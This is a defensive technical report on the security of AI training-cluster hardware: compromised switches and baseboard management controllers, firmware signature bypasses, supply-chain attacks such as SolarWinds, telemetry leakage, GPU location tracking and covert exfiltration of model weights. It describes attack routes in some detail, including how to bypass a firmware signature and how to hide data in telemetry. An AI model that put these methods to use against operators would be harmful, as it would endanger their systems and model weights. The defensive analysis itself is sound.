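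According to Sygnia's *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Leverages a Zero-Day to Deploy Malware*, the group had by then evaded detection in the victim's network for more than three years. It started on ordinary Windows computers, then moved to old Windows 2003 servers, which keep few logs and cannot run modern security software, then to F5 network appliances, and finally to the switches. The Record's *China’s ‘Velvet Ant’ hackers caught exploiting new zero-day in Cisco devices* dates the attack on the switches to April 2024 and reports that the group had first gathered administrator credentials.

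Administrators type commands into a restricted interface on a Nexus switch, and Cisco normally hides the underlying Linux system from customers. The group exploited a flaw that Cisco had not yet fixed, now listed as CVE-2024-20399, to escape the interface and run any command on the Linux system as root, the account with full control. It then installed a program that could run further commands, copy files in and out, and relay traffic to other machines.

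The stolen credentials were dangerous even without the flaw, because an administrator can use ordinary commands to change a switch's routes or copy one port's traffic to another. Breaking into the Linux system mainly gave the group a base for reaching other machines and a place to hide, because the victim could not inspect that system or run its own security software there. The group also gave its program the name of a genuine Cisco program and deleted the files once the program was running in memory.

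Sygnia found the program because the restricted interface logs administrators' commands. An anomaly on one switch led the investigators to this log, where they found strange encoded commands from a valid administrator account. They then reconstructed the deleted program from the switch's memory. An intruder with root access could probably erase such a log, so operators should copy each command to a separate machine as it arrives. Operators should also watch for connections that start at a switch, because switches forward other machines' traffic and seldom need to log in to a server themselves.

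Sygnia does not name the victim or report that the group copied traffic passing through the switches. The case therefore shows that a patient group can maintain access to a data-centre switch, but not that anyone has stolen a model that way. In a training cluster, an intruder with the same access could try to copy unencrypted gradients or weights from a port, but would need a machine able to receive 400 gigabits a second.

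### What a management controller can do

A switch's administrator controls part of the network, while the administrator of a baseboard management controller (BMC) controls a whole server. According to Moore's *Lights Out* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, one BMC login lets the administrator restart the server, install firmware updates, and use the server's keyboard, screen, mouse and text console. The administrator can also attach a disk image over the network and start the server from it, as if someone had plugged in a USB stick.

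An attacker who started a training server this way could read its local disks, unless the operator had encrypted them with a key that the attacker's system could not obtain. The restart would erase any weights in GPU memory, so the attacker would do better to look for checkpoints or plant software that runs after the server rejoins the job. Operators could mistake the restart for an ordinary cluster failure.

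An attacker could also use the BMC to copy stolen data out of the server. Its network port typically runs at 1 gigabit per second, fast enough to send a terabyte in a little over two hours. This assumes that the internal link between the server and its BMC is at least as fast, and that the management network connects to a machine from which the attacker can collect the data.

Administrators connect to BMCs through IPMI, whose current version dates from 2004, or through Redfish, a newer standard that works over web connections. Many servers also have an internal route to the BMC. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* warns that one of these routes, KCS, lets anyone with root access on the server send commands to the BMC without a separate password.

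This internal route matters most to companies that rent out whole servers, because their customers usually have root access. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a 2019 demonstration in which the company placed malicious BMC firmware on a rented cloud server. The firmware stayed there when the server passed to the next customer. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes another route, a flaw in Ironic, a program that clouds use to set up whole servers. The flaw let a user with permission to set up a server send commands to its BMC.

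### The MegaRAC flaw

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware, MegaRAC, from AMI. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker skip the Redfish login. The attacker needs only a connection to the BMC, either from the network or from the server itself. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the researchers used the flaw to create an administrator account on an HPE Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing. Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 for BMCs exposed to the internet, and 9.6 for those reachable only from a neighbouring network.

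The new administrator could install malware, replace firmware, or damage the hardware by raising its voltage. Eclypsium also describes an attack in which one BMC makes all the others on the same management network restart their servers endlessly. If this happened to the roughly 5,000 compute trays of the 20,000-GPU cluster, and a technician needed 30 minutes to restore each tray by hand, a team of 20 would need about 125 hours, or five days of work around the clock. The attack would spread that far only if the trays had the same flaw and the network allowed traffic between BMCs.

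News reports gave different lists of affected makers, partly because a maker can use MegaRAC without its servers having the flaw. SecurityWeek names HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as the makers of servers confirmed to be affected. Its longer list of AMI's customers includes NVIDIA and Dell. But according to Network World, Dell said the flaw did not affect its systems, which use Dell's own BMC software.

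AMI had fixed a similar login flaw in 2023. Eclypsium confirmed that this fix stopped the original attack, but could not tell whether the new flaw came from an incomplete repair or from some other change. The new fix took time to reach operators because AMI supplies it to server makers, who build it into their own firmware. HPE released its version on 20 March and Lenovo on 17 April. According to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, a repost of a June article, some Asus patches had appeared only in the weeks before that article. However, an April report dated the patch files to March.

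### What the listing by CISA establishes

Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it disclosed the flaw. On 25 June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. US federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

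CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines "exploitation" more broadly than most readers would expect. The definition requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, but it also includes failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. It excludes scanning for vulnerable machines and demonstrations by researchers.

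The listing is therefore good evidence that someone seriously tried to exploit the flaw, but not that any break-in succeeded. CISA did not identify an attacker or victim, or say how many attempts there were. Eclypsium argues that AI data centres are attractive targets for states because a training run costs millions of dollars and depends on thousands of BMCs. This is plausible, but the company sells tools for finding such flaws and cites no attack on an AI data centre.

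Attackers had used BMCs before. The iLOBleed malware, which researchers discovered in 2021, hid in the firmware of HPE's BMCs and destroyed data on the servers' disks. Reinstalling the operating system did not remove it.

### Supermicro's signature check

A baseboard management controller (BMC) that accepts only firmware with the maker's signature should keep malware out. Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU clusters, had this protection in its BMCs, but researchers bypassed it three times.

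NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, which Supermicro disclosed and patched in January 2025. The firmware security company Binarly then examined the patch. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, sets out how a Supermicro BMC checks a new firmware file:

1. The BMC takes the maker's public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the new file.
2. It reads a table in the new file that lists the parts of the firmware, and calculates a fingerprint of the parts that should be signed.
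3. It uses the key to check that the signature matches the fingerprint.

The weakness was in the second step, because the table came from the file that the BMC was checking. An attacker who rewrote the table could make the BMC check genuine code and then run different code. Supermicro's first patch restricted what the table could contain, but Binarly bypassed it and found a similar flaw on another motherboard. Supermicro released new fixes, which Binarly also bypassed. Ivanov (2026) concludes in *Have you patched?* that the fixes of January 2026, a year after the first patch, fixed the problem.

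One of the motherboards, the X13SEM-F, also had a root of trust, which is meant to stop a BMC from starting with altered firmware. On this board it checked only the bootloader, the small program that starts first, so Binarly's altered kernel, the core of the operating system, ran normally.

To use any of these flaws, an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or has to trick an administrator into installing the malicious firmware. A stolen password or a login flaw could provide that access. Someone who has it already controls the server, but the flaws would let them keep control after the operator changed the passwords and reinstalled the operating system, because the malicious firmware would still be there.

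No attacks using the Supermicro flaws are known. CISA listed exploitation of one of them as "none" in September 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025). Binarly tested two general server boards, so it did not demonstrate the attack on a GPU server. However, Ivanov writes that a wide range of Supermicro products use one of the two methods he bypassed.

### Evidence about AI servers from 2026

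Some companies that rent out GPUs have left much simpler openings. In May 2026 the Israeli security company Lava searched the internet for BMCs that answered IPMI requests and found 36,872. About two-thirds sent a hash, a scrambled value calculated from an account's password, to anyone who asked for it. An attacker can test guesses against the hash on a separate computer, so the BMC records no failed logins. The weakness is part of the IPMI 2.0 standard, and Dell says there is no patch for it, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

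Lava judged that an attacker could recover the passwords behind about a third of the hashes. Some of these passwords were in public word lists, and others followed the manufacturer's pattern for factory passwords. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava tested two current Supermicro servers at a US company that rents out GPU servers, under a policy that permitted such tests. Both still had recoverable factory passwords. Lava reported this the same day, and the company fixed the problem.

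Lava also found a ransom note on the login page of an exposed HPE controller. Someone had clearly accessed the controller and changed its settings, though it is unclear whether they encrypted any data as the note claimed. Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* reports the researchers' claim that attackers are already trying to break into exposed BMCs, but identifies no victims.

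HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented a larger study in August. He counted 123 flaws in the products of eight vendors, most of them unpatched at the time. Some of the exposed BMCs controlled servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs and had a web login with no password. One flaw, in the open-source project OpenBMC, let an attacker log in as any user. Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField data processing units also use OpenBMC code. A runZero researcher who signs as todb published the OpenBMC flaws on 15 September in *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). A BlueField card would be at risk only if an attacker could reach its IPMI service.

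Published totals for devices that disclose password hashes over IPMI differ. Moore found roughly 51,000 devices that answered IPMI requests, of which 23,000 to 25,000 sent out a password hash, close to Lava's 24,650. Spider's Web's *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* (2026) reports the same weakness in 75,000 of 86,000 exposed BMCs. The lower figure is more convincing because two separate searches produced similar counts.

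Internet scans can't detect a BMC on a properly isolated network, so they are better evidence about careless GPU rental companies than about the largest AI companies. Moore's figures from inside companies are more useful here. Almost 29% of 126,761 BMCs on private networks had a critical flaw. The sample came from runZero's customers, and it is unclear how many of them run training clusters. None of these sources reports an intruder in the BMCs of a large training run.

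### The steps of a secure update

Most of these flaws need a firmware update. An update passes through seven steps, and each protects against something different.

1. **Build.** The maker turns its source code into a firmware file. It has to protect the computers that do this as carefully as the code itself.
2. **Signature.** The maker signs the file with a private key, ideally one that never leaves a dedicated device. Supermicro kept the same key after its fixes, so the signatures on its old, flawed versions are still valid.
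3. **Delivery.** The file has to reach the operator unaltered and soon. The MegaRAC fix was slow here because it had to pass through each server maker.
4. **Verification.** The device checks the signature before it installs the file and again at every start. The check should cover all the code that the device will run. Supermicro's failed in both places.
5. **Rollback protection.** The device refuses older versions with known flaws. In 2025 the X13SEM-F still accepted them.
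6. **Recovery image.** The device keeps an intact copy of working firmware, which it can load if the update fails or someone damages the main copy. An attacker who can overwrite this copy too can disable the device until a technician repairs it.
7. **Staged rollout.** The operator updates a few devices before the rest. iLOBleed's victims failed at this last step: according to Spider's Web, HPE had patched the flaw four years earlier, but administrators had not installed the patch.

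Rollback protection and recovery can conflict. If a new firmware version makes servers crash, the operator will want to reinstall the old one, but rollback protection may block it. If the recovery image is several years old, an attacker might damage the main firmware to make the device load a version with a known flaw. The maker therefore has to update the recovery image too, preferably after the new version has proved reliable.

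Supermicro's current protection against rollback is also limited. The BMC rejects older files because their parts are in positions it no longer allows, and Ivanov does not describe any check of the version number. If a later release keeps the current layout, an attacker might still be able to replace it with an earlier release that has the same layout. Ivanov adds that on the X13SEM-F the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of its protected area. An intruder with root access to the BMC might be able to skip them.

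Velvet Ant used administrator credentials and a flaw that had no patch, rather than tampering with an update. Researchers told Cisco about the attacks in April 2024, according to Security Affairs' *China-linked APT Velvet Ant exploited zero-day to compromise Cisco switches*, and Cisco published its advisory on 1 July. During those months, operators could only protect their credentials and monitor their switches.

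### SolarWinds and the limits of a signature

An attack on the build step can defeat every later check. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program companies use to monitor their networks. By early 2020, intruders had put malware on the computers that built Orion. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. When a build began, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored version and restored the original afterwards, so a developer who reviewed the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong.

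SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual. The signature was valid because a signature shows only that the key holder approved the file. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the altered versions it released between March and June 2020. The intruders broke into far fewer, with the White House counting nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

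Firmware is open to the same kind of attack. If intruders altered an adapter's or a BMC's firmware during the build, the device would accept it and secure boot would start it. Supermicro's signature check would also accept such firmware, even if the check were sound, and the file would match the one on the maker's website.

A maker can reduce this risk by building the same source code on two separate systems and comparing the results. If the maker has removed harmless differences such as timestamps, the files should be identical, so an intruder would have to alter both builds in the same way to avoid detection. The comparison does not help if the maker is malicious or an employee adds the backdoor to the source code.

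### Forbidding vendors to update remotely

Some vendors can remotely update their equipment in a customer's data centre. Anyone who took over such a vendor's update system could install malicious firmware at many customers at once, at a time of their choosing. A government that controlled the vendor could order it to do the same. Forbidding vendors from updating equipment remotely would close this route.

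The ban would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, in which customers downloaded the altered program from the company's website. It also would not affect optical transceivers that follow the industry standard, since they receive firmware only from their host. And it would not address functions that the maker hid before delivery.

Banning remote vendor connections slows patching. A vendor with a remote connection can fix thousands of devices within days of finding a flaw. Without one, each operator has to notice the announcement, obtain the file and find time to install it. Eclypsium points out that updating BMCs requires downtime, and iLOBleed shows that some administrators wait a long time to update.

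Delaying updates also exposes an operator to more potential attackers, because many more people can exploit a published flaw than could misuse a vendor's update system. Eclypsium considers attacks on MegaRAC easy to write once the flaw has been located, and Binarly published example files for its Supermicro attacks. An operator that gives up fast patches to protect itself from a hostile vendor may therefore become an easier target for other attackers.

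A stricter ban that stopped the vendor from supplying any firmware would leave every flaw discovered later unpatched until the operator replaced the hardware. This could make sense if the operator considers the vendor more dangerous than any other attacker, but then the operator should probably not keep the equipment.

### Updates from the operator's own server

An operator can refuse vendors a direct connection and still install their patches. It sets up its own update server on an isolated management network, and only its own staff can start an installation. An update then goes through these stages:

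1. A computer outside the management network downloads the file, checks the maker's signature, and compares the file's hash with one that the maker published through another channel. A hash from the same website would be of little use if an intruder controlled the site.
2. Engineers install the file on test machines of the same model. They check that the machines restart, that recovery works, that older versions no longer install, and that the new firmware opens no unexpected connections.
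3. A second person approves the file, and staff copy it to the update server.
4. The server installs it on a small group of machines, then on larger groups, and records the version on each one.

The size of the first group determines which problems the operator is likely to notice. If an update breaks a fraction p of the machines, a trial on n machines will show at least one failure with probability

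1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an update has a 1% chance of breaking each machine, a trial on 50 machines has a 39% chance of showing the problem, and a trial on 300 has a 95% chance. Without a trial, the same update would break about 50 of the 5,000 trays.

Firmware updates need not delay a training run much. A 30-minute pause adds about 0.02% to a 90-day run. Operators can also install updates during interruptions that happen anyway, such as when a machine is out of service for repair.

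An operator can test a firmware patch carefully and still install it in time. One that spent three weeks testing HPE's MegaRAC patch of 20 March and another three installing it would have finished on 1 May, 55 days before CISA listed the flaw as exploited. The first attack may have come before the listing, so the operator also needs a faster procedure for urgent cases. It could test for a day or two, update the most exposed machines first, and block the vulnerable service on the network in the meantime.

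An isolated network provides much of the protection. Help Net Security and Network World both recommend one for BMCs, and Network World adds that each BMC should have its own network port. On many servers, the BMC shares a port with the main system. After a reset, such a BMC may obtain an address on whatever network the port is connected to, which is one way BMCs end up on the internet by accident. The operator should also prevent BMCs from contacting each other, so that an intruder in one BMC can't restart all the other servers, as in the attack that Eclypsium describes.

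Isolation would also have made the SolarWinds backdoor much less useful, because it had to contact an outside server for instructions. Testing alone might have missed the backdoor, because it stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and then disguised its traffic as Orion's own. An operator who ran a longer test and recorded every outgoing connection from the test machine would have had a better chance of catching it, but could still miss a backdoor that waits for a signal on the data path.

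An isolated management network does not protect a BMC from its own server. An attacker with root access to the server can reach the BMC through the internal KCS interface, so the operator should disable KCS where it is not needed. A company that rents out whole servers should reinstall the BMC's firmware between customers, from outside the server. If the existing firmware carries out the reinstallation, a malicious version could report success without replacing itself.

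The update server also becomes a valuable target, because whoever controls it can send a file to every machine in the cluster. The devices should therefore continue to require the maker's signature, which the operator's server cannot forge. An intruder would then need a flaw like Supermicro's or an old firmware version that the devices still accept. Small GPU companies may struggle to run such a system because they would need spare hardware of each model and staff who can test firmware. They could still start by replacing the factory passwords and taking the BMCs off the internet, which would have helped the provider in Lava's test.

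## What telemetry reveals and who receives it

The management network that delivers firmware updates also carries telemetry back from the hardware. This telemetry includes temperatures, error counts and traffic totals, but no weights, gradients or training text. Readings from thousands of components can show how big a training job is, how the operator has divided it among the GPUs, and when it stops. This becomes a security problem when someone other than the operator gets the data.

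### What the components report

The GPU row in this table comes from NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists the data the company's monitoring software reads from a GPU server. The other rows show what network hardware commonly reports.

| Component | Identity and condition | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Serial number, driver and firmware versions, temperature, power, memory errors | Bytes sent over NVLink and PCIe; share of time the calculation units are busy |
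| Network adapter | Hardware address, firmware version, temperature, link state | Bytes and packets in each direction, resent packets, congestion notices |
| Transceiver | Maker, serial number, firmware version, temperature, voltage, laser current, light levels | Transmission errors, on some modules |
| Switch | Software version, temperature, fans, name of the device on each port | Bytes, errors and lost packets per port; often records of who sent how much to whom |

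An operator who combines the device names from every switch gets the topology, a map of what connects to what. Firmware versions are also sensitive, because anyone with the full list can tell which devices still have a published flaw.

An operator can keep all of this telemetry on site. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, for example, collects readings on each server, and the operator can store them in its own database. Many vendors also offer a cloud service that receives the readings on the vendor's computers and shows them to the operator on a web page. The vendor's staff, an intruder in the vendor's systems, or a government with legal power over the vendor may then be able to see the readings.

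### Reconstructing training jobs from traffic records

Switches can produce flow records, which summarise each transfer without its contents. Customers who rent GPUs usually don't tell the provider how many machines a job uses or how they divide the work, for privacy reasons. Researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei's cloud company worked out both from flow records while trying to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *LLMPrism*).

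Each flow record contained a start time, a duration, a size, the addresses of the sender and receiver, and the switches in between. The method has three stages:

1. **Find the jobs.** GPUs exchange data only with others in the same job, so the program groups all GPUs that communicate, directly or through a chain of others. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, which can split one job into several groups. The program therefore merges groups that cover exactly the same servers, using the provider's map of the hardware.
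2. **Find out how the job is divided.** Averaging gradients between copies of the model, known as data parallelism, produces large transfers of varying sizes. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, in small transfers of equal size. The program splits the records into steps at the long pauses, and then counts the different sizes within a step. If one pair of GPUs shares gradients and a second pair overlaps with it, all of them must belong to the same gradient group, which corrects many errors.
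3. **Reconstruct the timeline.** The bursts of gradient traffic mark the end of each step, and the gaps between transfers show roughly when each GPU was calculating.

The program identified 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed the result with the jobs' owners. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every communicating pair correctly, also from one minute of records. Accuracy was 96% without the correction in the second stage. In another test on 1,024 GPUs, the reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of one recorded by software inside the job.

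These tests covered only internal users' jobs on one company's platform, and the timeline test covered a single job. The program also had the provider's hardware map, which an outsider would need to obtain. But the method relies on patterns that come from how companies train large models, so it would probably work elsewhere. Encryption would not prevent it, because it needs only addresses, sizes and times.

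### What a rival or a state could learn

Someone who also has GPU readings can estimate how much computation a training run used:

C ≈ N × P × a × t

N is the number of GPUs, P is the top speed of each, a is the share of that speed the job achieves, and t is the length of the run. Assuming a top speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each GPU, the cluster of 20,016 GPUs would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a 90-day run at 40% of that speed.

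A rival could then estimate the amount of training data, since training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. If the rival inferred from the size of the gradient exchanges that the model had a trillion weights, the run would have covered about 26 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the readings show how often the calculation units are busy rather than how many operations they perform, and because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token.

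A rival would also notice abandoned runs and frequent restarts, and could guess from the end of a long run that a new model was close to release. This information is commercially useful, though far less valuable than the model itself.

A state might care more about the hardware. Serial numbers and addresses could show how many advanced chips a company has and roughly where they are, which matters for export controls. A state planning sabotage could use the topology to see which switches the job depends on, and the timeline to see when an interruption would do the most damage. An attacker with a kill switch in some of the transceivers could use both.

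### China's questions about the H20

China's internet regulator raised this concern about NVIDIA's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 and asked for an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It cited unnamed US AI experts, who it said had disclosed that NVIDIA had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely.

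NVIDIA said its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). Soon afterwards, the company wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

The regulator had a reason to ask, because in May 2025 two members of the US Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to contain mechanisms for detecting smuggling. One of them, the physicist Bill Foster, said the technical tools already existed. However, NVIDIA's ability to build such a function does not show that the H20 contains one, and Tang mentions no test that found one in a chip.

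NVIDIA's denial is also hard to verify because outsiders cannot inspect most of the firmware, but they can test part of the claim by monitoring network traffic. A GPU has no network port of its own, so a location report or shutdown order would have to pass through the server and its network adapter. An operator who blocks all unapproved connections would stop both and could record the attempt. Blocking connections would not rule out a shutdown function that works without one, such as a timer.

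### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. It made the software generally available on 11 May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator installs a program, called the agent, on each GPU server. The agent sends telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard.

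For each server, the agent sends the hostname, private and public internet addresses, the hardware addresses of the network ports, software versions, and the serial numbers of GPUs and disks. It also regularly sends readings such as power, temperature, memory use, errors, and bytes sent over NVLink. NVIDIA's list includes no weights, training data or flow records, so NVIDIA could not apply the Huawei researchers' method directly. The GPU readings could still show when a job starts and stops. Readings taken several times during each training step might also show the steps, but the operator can lengthen the interval between readings.

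NVIDIA also plans to use the service to collect anonymous fault data from all customers and predict which parts will fail. This would help operators, most of whom see too few failures of any one kind to learn from. NVIDIA would also benefit from the data.

#### How it could show where a GPU is

Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could pinpoint each GPU's physical location. But the published list has no separate field for location. The public internet address indicates the rough location, although an operator can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. The operator can also label a group of servers with a site name, but the label's accuracy depends on the operator.

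EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays. This could work because light in a fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the question, the GPU can be at most

100 × t kilometres

away. A reply within 5 milliseconds to a computer in Singapore would put the GPU within 500 kilometres. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a reply late but not early, so a GPU can seem farther away than it is but not nearer.

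The GPU would have to sign the reply with its own key, because otherwise a computer close to Singapore could answer for it. Signing also takes time, and 10 milliseconds of uncertainty adds 1,000 kilometres to the possible distance. The service can verify such signatures only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20.

#### Whether it can control the hardware

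NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and unable to change how a GPU works. This claim is easier to check than the denial about the H20, because NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. A cautious operator can review the code, then build and install their own copy instead of using NVIDIA's.

The public code does not include the cloud service or the GPU firmware that supplies many of the readings. NVIDIA also tells administrators to run the agent's commands with full rights on the server. A malicious update could therefore do much more than read temperatures, which is a good reason to test the agent's updates as carefully as firmware.

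#### From optional to compulsory

When the software was new, Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. That changed for some customers in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. They would use the software to prove the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. By then, the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

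TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not give a starting date or say exactly how it checks locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties. A smuggler would not install the agent on a stolen server, but if an approved customer bought 1,000 GPUs and only 700 ever reported in, NVIDIA would know where to send an inspector.

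Some customers may accept this willingly. The United States introduced rules in November that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, said his company would use the software if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

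Congress may go further and require some form of tracking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which would impose this requirement, has support from both parties but has not yet passed. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with the company's chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

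None of this confirms what the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025. Fleet Intelligence is a separate program that the operator installs and can see running, and NVIDIA does not describe any way to use it to switch off a GPU. But a foreign neocloud that wants to keep buying from NVIDIA now effectively has to use it, and the US government will benefit from the data.

### Services for network equipment

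The H20 and Fleet Intelligence disputes are both about GPUs, but network equipment can reveal more about how a job is organised. The Fleet Intelligence agent monitors a server's InfiniBand connections, but NVIDIA lists no readings from switches or transceivers.

A newer NVIDIA product, Minerva, does cover the network. According to *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026), it combines telemetry from GPUs, network equipment, storage and job-scheduling software. It maps the GPUs, adapters, switches and cables, together with the jobs running on them, so an operator can trace a slow job to one faulty part. Anyone who obtained this map would have much of what the Huawei researchers had to work out from traffic. A buyer should therefore find out whether any of Minerva's data leaves the site.

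Other makers' services collect similar data. Arista's CloudVision continuously receives data from each switch, including port counters, transceiver readings, details of neighbouring devices and forwarding tables. Customers can run CloudVision themselves or use Arista's hosted version. With Cisco's Nexus Hyperfabric, customers design and manage a data-centre network through a Cisco cloud service, so the connection carries settings to the switches as well as telemetry from them. An intruder in such a service might be able to change the network, whereas the Fleet Intelligence agent is not supposed to be able to make changes to a GPU.

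The maker of a switch or adapter may also receive readings from the transceivers plugged into it, if the host's software forwards them.

### Undeclared radios in power inverters

An operator can read the documentation for a declared telemetry service, block its address or refuse to install it. None of this is possible for an undisclosed communication device in the hardware.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that people in the United States had found undocumented devices in Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert current from solar panels for use on the grid. Batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios. A cellular radio could bypass the owner's firewall because it connects to a mobile network instead of the owner's network.

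The evidence was thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. Later in 2025, Reuters reported on a US Federal Highway Administration advisory that also mentioned undocumented cellular radios in foreign-made inverters and battery systems, but the advisory may have been based on the same discoveries. Neither report included model numbers or a technical analysis that others could repeat, and neither showed that anyone had used a radio to disrupt equipment.

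An undocumented radio could also have an innocent explanation. A manufacturer may use one circuit board in several products, only some of which offer remote maintenance over a mobile network, and leave the radio out of the documents for the others. The owner would still have a connection to the outside that they don't know about.

These reports are not evidence that AI hardware contains hidden radios. A radio hidden in a server or switch and sending 10 megabits a second would need about nine days to transmit a one-terabyte model, assuming it could obtain the weights and had a usable signal. A transceiver would be a poor hiding place because it has little spare room and its metal case would block much of the signal. Operators can look for radios by opening or X-raying a sample of devices, comparing the parts with the maker's list, and scanning for transmissions near the racks. The scan would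 miss a radio that was switched off at the time, but the physical checks could still find it.

### Limits on what leaves the cluster

An operator can keep declared telemetry entirely on its own computers. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide for the Fleet Intelligence agent explains how to write readings only to local files and how to make them available to the operator's own monitoring system. A separate command deletes the agent's login details, after which the agent stops reporting to the service. An operator that collects telemetry only locally loses the vendor's comparison with other customers' failures. A neocloud that has to prove its location to NVIDIA may not have this choice.

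If some data has to leave, the operator can send it through a single relay instead of letting every server connect to the vendor. The agent can report to any server that accepts OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry format, so it could report to the relay. The relay's firewall should permit connections only to a short list of addresses. This stops a compromised server from sending stolen data to an attacker's computer, but the server could still send it out through the approved service. Vendors' connections are usually encrypted, so the relay should receive the data in readable form and check it before encrypting it for the vendor.

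A data diode can make the export one-way. It has only a light transmitter on the sending side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can come back through it. But normal internet connections depend on replies, and the Fleet Intelligence agent needs them when it first registers and when it requests a fresh random number to prove a GPU's identity. The operator would therefore have to put a computer outside the diode to talk to the vendor, and the identity check would not work in its usual form.

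The relay can also remove fields that the vendor does not need. It could replace serial numbers, hostnames and internet addresses with random codes, and use hourly averages instead of frequent readings that might show individual training steps. Removing identifiers alone achieves less, because the number of GPUs and the times when they all stop could still identify a large company. Filtering also conflicts with some uses, because a vendor cannot replace a faulty GPU under warranty or confirm its location without knowing which GPU it is.

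An attacker who controlled the firmware that produces the readings could hide secret data even in a filtered report. If the attacker hid one byte a minute in the last digits of each GPU's readings, the 20,016 GPUs together would send about 2,700 bits a second. Sending a terabyte of weights at that rate would take 95 years, but a single GPU could send a 256-bit encryption key in 32 minutes. Rounding the readings would remove most of the space for hidden data.

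To check whether these limits work, the operator needs traffic records from a source other than the devices being checked. Jiang and colleagues took their flow records from switches that copied parts of the traffic to a separate server. An intruder on the switch could alter those records, although one on a GPU server could not. A passive optical tap avoids relying on the switch by diverting a little of the light from a fibre to a recorder. Recording every link in a training cluster would be impractical, but recording the links that lead outside is easier because there are few of them and they carry much less traffic.

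The recorder can compare the volume of telemetry with what the servers should be sending. If the 5,004 servers each send an assumed 50 kilobytes a minute, the total is about 360 gigabytes a day. A thief who disguised one terabyte as telemetry and sent it over 30 days would add 33 gigabytes a day, or about 9%, which a careful operator could notice. The same terabyte spread over a year would add less than 1%, and the operator would probably have to inspect the contents to find it.

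## Attestation of network devices

Telemetry usually includes each device's firmware version, but a compromised device can report a false one. Attestation provides better evidence. The device returns a signed report of the firmware it started with, and a verifier program on another machine checks the report against the firmware the operator expects. The hard part is building a device that prevents its own firmware, if malicious, from forging the report.

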